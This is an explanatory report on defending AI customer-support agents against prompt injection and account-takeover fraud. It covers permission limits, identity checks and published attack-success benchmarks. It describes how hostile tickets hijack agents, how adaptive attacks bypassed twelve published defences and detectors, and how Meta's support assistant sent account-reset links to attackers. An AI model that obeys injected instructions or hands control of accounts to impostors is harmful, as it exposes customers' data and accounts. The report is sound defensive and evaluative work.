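The ticketing system could issue a pass for one customer's records when it opens a ticket, and each tool would check the pass before acting. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the compiler, in which the right to use a file came with the request. The model must not be able to write or change the pass, because an attacker may have written part of what the model reads. When accounts were taken over through Meta's support assistant, the ability to call a function was the only authorization, according to Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026).

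### Read-only access

An agent with read-only access can't issue refunds, change email addresses or delete records. In the Supabase demonstration, read-only mode would also have stopped the leak, because the agent exposed the data by writing it to the ticket. Supabase recommends this mode for anyone who has to connect an agent to real data.

Read-only access would have done little for Okta, where the harm came from reading data. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, since an agent can show data to the wrong person without altering it. A support agent may also have a separate tool for sending replies, which a read-only database role doesn't restrict.

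Read-only access also prevents an agent from doing much of its work. The agent can explain why a wardrobe is late but can't book a new delivery. The company can make narrow exceptions, such as letting the agent change a delivery date but not the email address that controls the account.

### Access to the ticket's own customer

Row-level security can restrict an agent to one customer's records. Each row in the orders table carries a customer number. When the ticketing system opens a ticket, it sets the customer's number for the agent's database session, and the database applies it as a condition to every query. If the agent requests all orders, it gets only that customer's orders. This works only if the agent's role isn't exempt from the rules, the model can't set the number itself, and the company has identified the customer correctly.

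Suppose the furniture shop now has 4 million customers and a hostile ticket hijacks its agent. If the agent's role gives it access to every customer's record, the attacker can reach all 4 million. If the role is limited to the customer who filed the ticket, the attacker can reach only that customer's record, which is usually the attacker's own. But an innocent customer may submit hostile text that someone else wrote, for example by forwarding an email to the shop, and then the innocent customer's record is exposed.

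The larger number matters because, under the broad role, an attacker could get the address of any one of the 4 million people in a single reply. The agent is unlikely to email anyone all 4 million records, since that would take 20,000 replies if each had room for 200 addresses.

Narrowing the agent's role is easier to verify than making the model harder to fool. If one hostile ticket in 100 succeeds, each hostile ticket puts an average of 40,000 records within reach under the broad role (4,000,000 ÷ 100) and 0.01 under the narrow one. To reach 0.01 with the broad role, the shop would need a model that fell for only one hostile ticket in 400 million. No shop could run enough tests to confirm a rate that low, but it can check a database rule in an afternoon by logging in with the agent's role and asking for someone else's order.

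The restriction also blocks some legitimate work. A parcel may have gone to a neighbour who is also a customer, or one person may have two accounts and want to merge them. The agent would have to hand these cases to an employee. It also couldn't search other customers' old tickets for similar complaints, so the shop would need to give it a separate collection of solved problems with the personal details removed.

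### Caps on spending and volume

Two refund requests can use the same tool and differ only in the amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends setting limits on the details of each action, such as the recipient and the amount, and on how much data a tool returns. A cap of 20 customer records per ticket would change the furniture shop's position as follows:

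| Agent's role | Records within reach of one ticket | Most that one hijacked ticket can take | Most that 100 hijacked tickets can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer, no cap | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Every customer, 20 records per ticket | 4,000,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| The ticket's customer only | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The cap limits bulk theft but does almost nothing to stop an attacker looking for one person, who needs only one of the 20 records. At Twitter, a cap on password resets might have reduced the total of 130 accounts, but it wouldn't have protected the famous accounts the attackers chose first. The attackers also had several employees' logins, so they could have got around a cap on each login by switching between them. A company also needs a cap on the total across all logins.

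Limits on the agent's account can also reduce financial losses. If a shop's agent can refund up to $40 per ticket, an attacker who hijacks it through 100 tickets could cost the shop $4,000. A combined limit of $1,000 a day would stop the refunds after 25 tickets. The shop can also require that refunds go to the original card and never exceed what the customer paid, so a stranger would have little to gain.

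However, a daily limit can delay refunds for honest customers. If a factory ships a bad batch of wardrobes, the 26th customer to ask for a $40 refund that day has to wait for an employee. An attacker could also use up the limit on purpose to cause delays. The shop should set the limit with its busier days in mind and alert someone when refunds approach it. The refund software has to track the total and enforce the limit, because an attacker's ticket could persuade the agent to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

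### Credentials that expire

The intruder used Okta's service account for almost three weeks. If a ticketing system issued a new credential for each ticket and cancelled it after 15 minutes, an old one found in an employee's saved passwords wouldn't work. Short lifetimes matter more for programs than for people. As KrebsOnSecurity explains, a company can't protect a service account with multifactor login, such as a code sent to a phone, because no person is there to enter the code. The site quotes Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who suggested that Okta should have regularly changed the account's tokens and restricted which network addresses could use the account.

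Vendors have begun adding temporary access to their products. Okta now lets its customers grant an administrator's role only for as long as someone needs it. Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) announced database access tied to a particular role and an expiry time.

Expiry deals with stolen keys and leftover access, like the GitHub connection in Beede's study, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from acting while its credential is still valid. A company can also keep the credential away from the model. Anthropic's *Agent identity* describes an agent that works in an isolated environment without the keys to the company's other systems. A separate program checks each outgoing request and attaches the key only if the rules allow the request. A hostile message can't make the agent reveal a key it has never had, though it may still get the agent to make a harmful request that the rules permit.

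A company that issues a credential for every ticket also depends on the system that issues the credentials. If that system fails, the agents stop, and if an attacker takes it over, the credentials' short lifetimes offer no protection.

### Finding the smallest workable set

Accounts collect unnecessary permissions because an unused permission causes no visible trouble. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed.

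According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all of its tools, whatever the current task. The paper describes least privilege as necessary for agents but hard to define, because a general-purpose agent might have to do almost anything and its user may know nothing about security. Least privilege is easier to define for a support desk, because the company knows what sorts of tickets arrive and can list the tools each sort requires. An agent that handles complaints about damaged furniture needs access to the order record, a way to send spare parts and perhaps the ability to issue a capped refund, but it doesn't need to reset passwords.

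If a model sorts the tickets, an attacker may be able to write one that the model puts in a category that gives the agent more powerful tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns of a similar problem with systems that work out permissions from the wording of a task. The safest course is to leave the most dangerous tools out of every category.

Companies also shouldn't rely on the model to pick the less powerful of two tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests across 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines two remedies: instructions to prefer the least powerful tool and retry it before using a stronger one, and additional training to do the same. Better tool choice would reduce accidents, but a hijacked agent follows someone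 else's instructions, so companies need to withhold the tools they don't want it to use.

A support agent reads text from strangers all day, so it makes more sense to start with a short list of permissions and add to it. Anthropic says the teams that get the most out of Claude Tag do the reverse, granting it generous access from the start and then paring it back, which may suit an agent that works mainly with colleagues. For the first month, the shop could record every action that its limits blocked and have someone sort the legitimate requests from the attacks. If 300 of 10,000 tickets hit a limit, 290 of them were legitimate and each of those took an employee five minutes, the limits would add about 24 hours of work a month. The shop could then see which limit caused most of that work and decide whether to loosen it.

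## Checking who is asking before an account is changed

A rule that limits an agent to the ticket's own customer works only if the company knows who that customer is. Many support desks assume that a message from the email address on an account was sent by the account's owner. Online services may rely on the desk's own address in a similar way, by sending a link to an address at the company's domain and treating whoever opens it as an employee. The support desk is therefore part of how people prove who they are, even if the company set it up to answer customers' questions.

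Both assumptions are weak. Anyone can write any address in an email's sender line. Mail servers can catch many forgeries, but their checks mostly confirm which domain sent a message, not which person wrote it. A support mailbox also differs from an employee's because it takes in mail from strangers, which a help portal may then show to other strangers.

### A mailbox that outsiders could read

In 2017, the Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire used this weakness to get into companies' internal chat. Slack let a company admit anyone with an email address at the company's domain. GitLab, which hosts software projects, gave users unique addresses ending in gitlab.com for reporting problems by email. According to The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017), De Ceukelaire signed up for GitLab's Slack with one of these addresses. Slack's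 confirmation link arrived as a problem report in his own project, where he could open it.

De Ceukelaire called the flaw Ticket Trick. SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* explains that it also affected companies with a single support address. Many of these companies let people register on a support portal under any email address without confirming it, and the portal then displayed the tickets filed under that address. Those tickets could include confirmation links from other services.

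Slack checked that the newcomer could read mail at the company's domain, which was a sensible test as long as only employees could do that. The helpdesk showed a ticket to the person who appeared to have filed it. Each practice was reasonable until someone combined the two, as with Hardy's compiler.

De Ceukelaire found the basic flaw in half of the support products he examined. Once inside a company's chat, he said, an intruder could often find passwords, company secrets and customer information that employees had pasted into channels open to everyone. He saw no sign that anyone had broken in before him. This is fairly good evidence that no one had, because only one person could register a given address, so he would have found it already taken.

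In response, GitLab made its Slack workspace invitation-only, and Vimeo paid De Ceukelaire $2,000. Slack also paid him, although the flaw was in other companies' helpdesks. It began sending its confirmations from addresses that outsiders couldn't predict, which helped companies with insecure portals but not those that, like GitLab, gave outsiders addresses at their main domain. Microsoft, which owns the chat service Yammer, told The Next Web that the technique was not a vulnerability because an attacker would first have to compromise an account. De Ceukelaire had created new Yammer accounts without compromising an existing one.

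De Ceukelaire's main advice was to put support mail on a separate domain, as LinkedIn and GitHub did, because an address ending in reply.linkedin.com doesn't pass for an employee's. The change is easy to make, but it leaves another problem he noticed. Some companies had registered their social media accounts with their support address, so password reset links for those accounts could show up on a support page. Those accounts need a mailbox that neither customers nor a support agent can read.

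### The 2024 dispute at Zendesk

Seven years later, a 15-year-old bug hunter named Daniel found that outsiders could read other people's support tickets at companies that used Zendesk. An outsider could send an email with a customer's address forged as the sender, which Zendesk's software accepted as proof that the customer had sent it, and use it to get access to the customer's ticket. Daniel reported this through Zendesk's bug bounty, which the company HackerOne helped run. The reviewers rejected the report because it relied on forged email, which the bounty's rules excluded. Daniel asked for someone at Zendesk to look at it and got another refusal.

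He then found that the flaw again gave access to some companies' Slack workspaces, despite Slack's changes in 2017, and spent about a week warning Zendesk's clients one by one. Some turned off the feature that shared tickets, while others replied that the problem was Zendesk's. Zendesk then took up his report, asked him to keep it confidential, and confirmed a fix on July 2, 2024, about two months after he had submitted the report. The clients paid him more than $50,000 in total, but Zendesk paid him nothing.

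Zendesk said Daniel had forfeited his reward because he broke the bounty's terms by telling third parties about the flaw before it was fixed. It also said it had no evidence that a criminal had used the flaw. Bounties commonly forbid telling third parties because every extra person who knows about an open flaw might misuse it. But Zendesk had already declined to act, and Daniel's warnings let its clients protect themselves weeks before the fix.

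The exclusion was the bigger mistake. CX Today's *Hacker Exposes Zendesk Security Flaw, Accesses Confidential Customer Info* quotes the reviewers' reasoning that the root cause, forged email, fell "squarely" within the excluded issues. Forged email is usually a nuisance, but it becomes serious when a system treats the sender line as identification, as a helpdesk does. A helpdesk vendor therefore has more reason than most to want such reports. GoDaddy's bounty was similarly unhelpful in excluding its support console.

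Zendesk's fix used the scores from a second spam filter and automatically held back certain kinds of message, including Apple's verification emails. The list of held messages resembles the list of forbidden files that Hardy rejected, because someone has to add to it whenever another service starts sending codes by email. Zendesk said it would also keep working on ways to authenticate senders. It advised clients to verify users in two steps and to move support mail to a subdomain, which is close to what De Ceukelaire had recommended in 2017.

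The underlying weakness still existed in October 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes how criminals exploited a widespread lack of authentication in Zendesk to flood people's inboxes with threatening messages. Brian Krebs received thousands of notices about new tickets, sent under the names of Zendesk clients such as Discord, NordVPN and *The Washington Post*. The messages were harassment, and nobody lost an account. But an agent that trusted the address on one of those tickets would have treated the ticket as a request from Krebs.

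De Ceukelaire has since turned to AI. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that his research for a talk at DEF CON 34 earned more than $50,000 in bounties.

### A human help desk and an impostor

Human staff have also given accounts to the wrong people. In July 2025, Clorox, the American cleaning products maker, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk. According to Clorox's complaint, someone phoned the desk in August 2023 and claimed to be an employee who couldn't log in, and the desk issued new credentials and reset the employee's multi-factor login without checking the caller's identity. Clorox put its losses from the attack that followed at about $380 million.

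Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk work, not to manage cybersecurity, and that Clorox's own defences were inadequate. Clorox's complaint, which gives only one side, also alleges that help-desk staff skipped the procedure it had given them for checking callers. If so, their tools must have let them skip it. An employee can forget a written procedure, or drop it for a caller who sounds stressed, much as a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

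A person in the same job might not have stopped an impostor in this case either. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who considers chatbots as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. But chatbots work faster. An impostor on the phone can deal with only one employee at a time, and someone may notice the tenth suspicious call of the day. Meta advertised that its assistant typically responds in under five seconds, and software can hold many conversations at once.

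### Instagram's recovery assistant

Meta had good reasons to make account recovery easier. A security blog quoted by KrebsOnSecurity complained that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that AI was making recovery faster and simpler, and that the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. Meta introduced the support assistant in March 2026.

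Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to affected users, dates the incident from April 17 to May 31. During those 45 days, an outsider could request a password reset for someone else's Instagram account and have the link sent to any address they chose, because Meta's systems didn't check that the address belonged to the account. Whoever opened the link could set a new password and, on many accounts, log in.

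404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* first reported the attack. Accounts taken over around that time included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the U.S. Space Force. Attackers put pro-Iranian images on some of them. According to KrebsOnSecurity, they also boasted of seizing short account names with a combined resale value of over $500,000.

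Meta discovered the flaw on May 31, as instructions for using it were spreading on the messaging service Telegram. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media's finding that people on Telegram had been discussing it since March, weeks before the start date Meta gave. People may have talked about the flaw before anyone used it successfully, or Meta may have missed the earliest cases.

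Meta turned off the tool the same day, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports that takeovers continued after Meta announced a fix. Some victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. A company whose agent can transfer control of an account therefore needs to give customers who can no longer log in a way to reach an employee who can restore their access.

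An intruder could have seen details including direct messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, and might also have got into any Facebook or Threads account the owner had linked. Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

### How many accounts, and why not more

Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The true number may be lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports 37 affected people in that state and calls the figure an upper bound. Meta had counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered, but some of them may have been recovering their own accounts.

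SecurityWeek is similarly cautious about the total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, instead gives it as "at least 20,225", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's explanation.

Maine's entry doesn't show whether the total of 20,225 accounts covers only the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the country's population, but their 67 accounts are about 0.3% of the total. The total therefore probably includes many people in other countries, unless the attackers happened to target relatively few people in those two states.

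The count also leaves out accounts that the attackers tried and failed to enter. According to Engadget, attackers could request a password reset on accounts that required a second factor, such as a login code, but couldn't take those accounts over. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the people who released the instructions admitted the method failed on such accounts. It adds that even a code sent by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

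The second factor worked because the login page required it and the assistant could not change that requirement. An attacker who got a new password from the assistant would still need the code. But users had to turn this protection on themselves, so Meta was relying on each customer's caution to make up for its own missing check. The protection would also have been useless if the assistant could turn it off on request, as Clorox says its help desk did for the caller.

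### Was the model persuaded?

Most news reports described a chatbot that was easily fooled, but Meta maintains in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" left the email address unchecked. The first explanation seems to call for a model that is harder to fool, and the second for better ordinary code.

Meta had an interest in blaming a missing check rather than the assistant, which it had launched with some publicity in March. The claim that the recovery tool was working properly is also questionable, because the tool was sending reset links to strangers. Even so, most of the evidence points to the missing check as the cause.

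The attackers asked for help with an account and gave a new email address, and they apparently didn't have to trick the model into abandoning its task. An honest owner who had lost access to an old inbox might make the same request, so the model couldn't have told an attacker from an owner by the conversation alone, however capable it was. It needed a fact from outside the conversation, such as the address on file.

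This case would better support the persuasion theory if the assistant had normally refused such requests and the attackers had found wording that got it to comply, or if it had been able to see the address on file and had ignored the mismatch. Meta's letter doesn't cover either possibility. A model that was given the correct address and told to compare it with the one in the request might well have caught many of these attempts. Goldin is right that chatbots can be talked into things, but this case is weaker evidence of that than the headlines suggested.

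Under either explanation, the remedy is a check in ordinary code. If the model was persuaded, the check would have stopped the reset anyway. If the check was missing, the company has to write it. Training the model to be more suspicious would help only under the first explanation, and only up to a point. Suppose a model refuses 99 of every 100 fraudulent requests, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the code sends reset links only to the address on file, all 100 attempts fail.

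### A check that the conversation can't waive

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop asks the support agent to change the email address on an account. In the safest arrangement, the agent can only start the process, and the shop's account software does the rest. The software sends a code to the contact details already on file and shows the customer a page for entering it. If the code is right, the software changes the email address and notifies the old one.

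The model must not be able to choose where the code goes. The crucial weakness at Meta was that the person asking for access also supplied the address that would receive the code. The tool also should not have a setting such as "customer verified" that the model fills in, because a hostile ticket could cause the model to fill it in wrongly. The account software should record a successful check in a field that only the software can write to, and tie that record to one account and one action, so that a customer who has proved ownership of account B cannot use that check to change account A.

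Customers should also enter the code on a separate page instead of typing it into the chat. Otherwise the code ends up in transcripts and notes that other people and programs read. The shop would also be teaching customers to give codes to anyone who asks in a chat, which is what phishing gangs want.

The check need not be equally strict for every request. A desk could sort its evidence roughly as follows:

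| What the desk has | What it shows | What the shop might allow |
|---|---|---|
| A claim in the chat or ticket | Nothing | General advice |
| The sender line of an email | Possibly control of that address | Opening a ticket and replying to the address on file |
| An order number | The person has seen the order or its packaging | Telling them the delivery date |
| A current login | Someone can use the account now | Changing a delivery date |
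| A code sent to a contact already on file | Someone controls that inbox or phone now | Changing the account's email address |

An agent can answer an emailed question quite safely if it replies to the address on file, because a forger wouldn't receive the reply. The risk arises when the agent changes something or replies to an address supplied in the message.

The location of the check in the company's code also matters. Meta promised to fix the check at Instagram's "recovery entry point" before bringing the tool back, and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. The review is needed because a company may offer recovery through a web form, an app, a phone desk and an AI agent. If each has its own check, a programmer who adds a fifth route can forget to include one. Putting the check in the function that sends the reset link prevents this, because every route, including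 any added later, has to pass through it.

A tester can check this without involving the model by using the agent's credentials to call the reset function directly, with one customer's account and another person's email address. The function should refuse. The test takes minutes, and the team should repeat it whenever someone changes the code that handles account recovery. Testing only by chatting with the assistant is less reliable, because the model might refuse a request that the function would have accepted.

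### Customers who have lost the old address

Account recovery services exist largely for customers who can no longer open the inbox on file and have also changed their phone number. A strict check turns these customers away along with the thieves. Meta faced this pressure. Anyone who designs a recovery process has to accept that some honest people will struggle to get back into their accounts.

The shop can estimate how many customers can't receive a code. If 200 of its 10,000 monthly tickets ask for a new email address and 170 of those customers can receive a code at a contact on file, 30 can't. If an employee spends 20 minutes on each, the checks take ten hours a month. The employee needs evidence of the customer's identity, such as the amount of a small charge to the card that paid for the last order, which the customer could read off a bank statement. Without such evidence, an impostor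 could fool the employee instead of the model, as the Clorox complaint suggests.

A waiting period also helps. The shop could notify every old contact and wait three days before making the change, so that the real owner can object. This fails if the owner is on holiday, and it annoys customers who need their account today. If a thief has already taken over the account, the contact on file may be the thief's own, so the shop should keep previous addresses for some weeks after any change and notify those too.

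How strict a company should be depends on how easily the customer could do without the account. Someone who can't prove they own a furniture shop account can open a new one and lose little more than their order history, so the shop can reasonably refuse them access. An Instagram user wants to recover their name, followers and photographs, which a new account wouldn't replace. Meta therefore has a stronger case for offering a way around the usual check, but also much more to lose if the wrong person uses it.

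## Judging how well a model resists instructions in customer text

Permission limits and identity checks restrict the harm a hijacked agent can do, but how often customer text hijacks it depends largely on the model. Developers now publish figures on this in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures are hard to use on their own. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted, ranges from 0% to 56.87%, depending on the test and the safeguards switched on.

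### Why marking text as data doesn't bind a model

In HTML, the language of web pages, a less-than sign opens a tag, and a tag can introduce program code. Output encoding works because the browser never treats the encoded form of that sign as the start of a tag, whatever a customer's name contains.

A language model has no such rule. Software splits the shop's instructions, the customer's record and the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives them as one sequence and predicts the next token. David C points out that nothing in this process separates data from instructions. A developer can put markers around the customer's message, and the model may have learned to pay attention to them, but the markers are also tokens, so they influence the prediction without restricting it.

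Support desks have a further problem that encoding never had to solve, because customers are supposed to ask for things. "Please send a new door" is an instruction in customer text, and an agent that ignored such requests would be useless. Even a perfect marker around the message wouldn't show which requests the customer is entitled to make.

David C doesn't expect a complete fix, and concludes that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. People who put more faith in training reasonably reply that a model doesn't need a formal boundary if it learns to behave as though one existed. Human employees also read instructions and data in the same language, and most would ignore the odd paragraph in the wardrobe ticket.

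Training has also produced large gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a method in which an automated attacker, GPT-Red, produces injections and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

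The two positions are closer than they look. David C is right that nothing guarantees a model will treat a ticket as data, but without a guarantee the failure rate could be one in ten attempts or one in a million. Only testing can show which, and the result depends heavily on who attacks the model.

### Training, marking and detectors

Developers train models to follow a priority order, often called an instruction hierarchy. Instructions from the company that deploys the model outrank those from the user, and text from elsewhere, such as a web page or a stored ticket, should have no authority of its own. OpenAI reports that Astra followed this order in 99.99% of tests in which users tried to override the deploying company's instructions.

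Indirect attacks have been harder to resist. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an earlier OpenAI model rarely failed when attackers typed to it directly but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. A support desk faces both kinds of attack, so a company comparing models should ask for the failure rate on each.

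The company's own programmers can also mark untrusted passages. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the real task after the untrusted text so that the model is more likely to stick to it. Supabase's warning around query results is similar. These measures require little more than a few extra tokens. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking makes injection harder, and thinks that even simple tags around outside text can help.

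A detector is a separate model that looks for attacks. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, inspect the result of each tool call before the main model acts on it. In some products, Anthropic adds a second classifier that can block a dangerous action before it runs, so an attacker has to get past both.

Detectors create more daily work because they also stop harmless messages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of the furniture shop's 10,000 monthly tickets. Employees would have to read about 100 harmless tickets, which would take around eight hours at five minutes each. If ten hostile tickets arrived that month and the detector caught eight, employees would see about 12 false alarms for every attack caught, and they might start approving flagged tickets without reading them.

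David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises companies to distrust any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences more rigorously than the inventors had. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had no obvious interest in making such defences look weak. They criticised inventors for usually testing against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attacking program not adapted to the defence. A defence can do well on a fixed list because its designers had similar attacks in mind when they built it.

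For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to break it. In all the automated methods, a program proposed a text, observed how the defended model responded, and used the result to propose a better one. Some versions altered promising texts, some trained an attacking model by rewarding its successes, and some used calculations from inside the target model. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. The team gave the automated attackers ample computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how little computing an attack would need.

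| Kind of defence | Success of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Wording or marking the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%. RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: every case tested. MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case. MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

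Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reportedly let through 2%. The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. For example, RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly guard against jailbreaks, and the attack on StruQ only had to make the model produce a set phrase.

MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. An attacker who knew nothing about this defence still succeeded 76% of the time. Keeping it secret made some difference, but not enough for a company to rely on.

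On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Many of the texts that got past detectors resembled routine office notices about a policy or a required step. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary business mail. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they block some careless or unskilled attackers.

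The trained defences had learned mostly from fixed or weak attacks, so these results don't show that all training will fail. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, where researchers met the same problem a decade earlier, training brought real improvement when it kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. The model improved only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red resembles this more demanding approach, so the best argument for training comes from outside the 12 defences. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red for the internal test that Astra passed 99.79% of the time, so results from other attackers are more informative.

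### What the published rates count

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models across 41 scenarios. Several scenarios resembled work in an internal tool. Participants planted text in places such as a message, a review or a content moderation dashboard, and tried to make the agent take a harmful action related to its task. For instance, an agent sorting email might mark a notice about a contract deadline as read, causing its user to miss the deadline.

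An attempt was one chat in which a participant tried one text on one model in one scenario. After seeing the agent's response, the participant could submit the attack for judging. With duplicates removed, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Those same successes give a rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate per attempt, which was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

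In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it. This makes sense for an assistant whose user reads each reply. But at a support desk that sends replies automatically, nobody may be watching, and a visible attack does as much damage as a hidden one. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of those cases also met the concealment requirement, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A support desk should plan around the 2% figure.

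In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote anything, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. A customer in a live chat can read the agent's answer and try again in the same conversation.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that worked through tools, as a support agent does. They hijacked these agents in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the link between a model's score on science questions and its resistance to attacks was weak and could have been due to chance.

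Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026, with rounds as recent as August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection. It also turns successful attacks into a benchmark by replaying them against newer models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reported results in September 2026 on nearly identical sets of about 1,800 attacks. The main results for the newer models are as follows:

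| Test | What counted as an attempt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | One query to the model during a GPT-Red attack | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | One recorded attack | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Up to 15 recorded attacks on a scenario, with one success enough | Fable 5.1: 1.0%. Astra: 8.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash: 9.2% |
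| Trained attacker, coding tasks | Each of 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios | Fable 5.1: 9.26%, or 2.05% with detectors |
| Stronger trained attacker, coding tasks | The same | Fable 5.1: 56.87%, or 12.80% with detectors |

The figure for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Gray Swan's tests, published in Anthropic's card. Most of the other developers' models in that comparison fell to between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. OpenAI reported 27.0% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra was a clear improvement. The comparison between companies is rough because they didn't all run the test with the same safeguards.

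The most encouraging result for a support desk is that none of the recorded attacks worked on Fable 5.1 in tool-use scenarios, even within 15 attempts. But people wrote those attacks for other models. Anthropic excludes models that the competitions targeted because the recorded attacks suit them too well for a fair comparison. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model resists reused attacks, but a determined attacker would write new ones.

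The trained attackers come closer to that. Gray Swan's tool Shade learns from its failures on the same 40 coding scenarios it is later scored on. The stronger version trained for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since a real attacker seldom gets to practise on the target. The coding results also don't transfer directly to a refund tool. When Shade attacked Fable 5.1 on tasks that involved clicking through a screen, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

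The 56.87% is explained by Anthropic's use of a classifier that diverts requests that look like dangerous hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Many of the coding tests set off the classifier. Every successful attack by the stronger Shade hit the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. This is good evidence for the view that training will keep improving resistance to attacks, although the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests and left Fable 5.1 the easier ones. Anthropic's customers get both models, however, so an attacker can succeed by hijacking the older one.

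### Two hundred tries and three hundred tests

Suppose each hostile ticket has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the furniture shop's agent, regardless of what happens with the others. A single ticket fails with probability 0.995, so all 200 fail with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 0.21% rate in OpenAI's internal test, that chance is still about 34%.

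A similar calculation shows how little a clean test proves. Suppose the shop runs 300 tests and the agent passes all of them. If the true failure rate were 1%, the agent would have had about a 5% chance of doing this well (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so the shop would need about 3,000 clean tests to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%. An agent that passed all 300 tests could still have a true failure rate of 1%, and an attacker with 200 independent tries would then succeed about 87% of the time.

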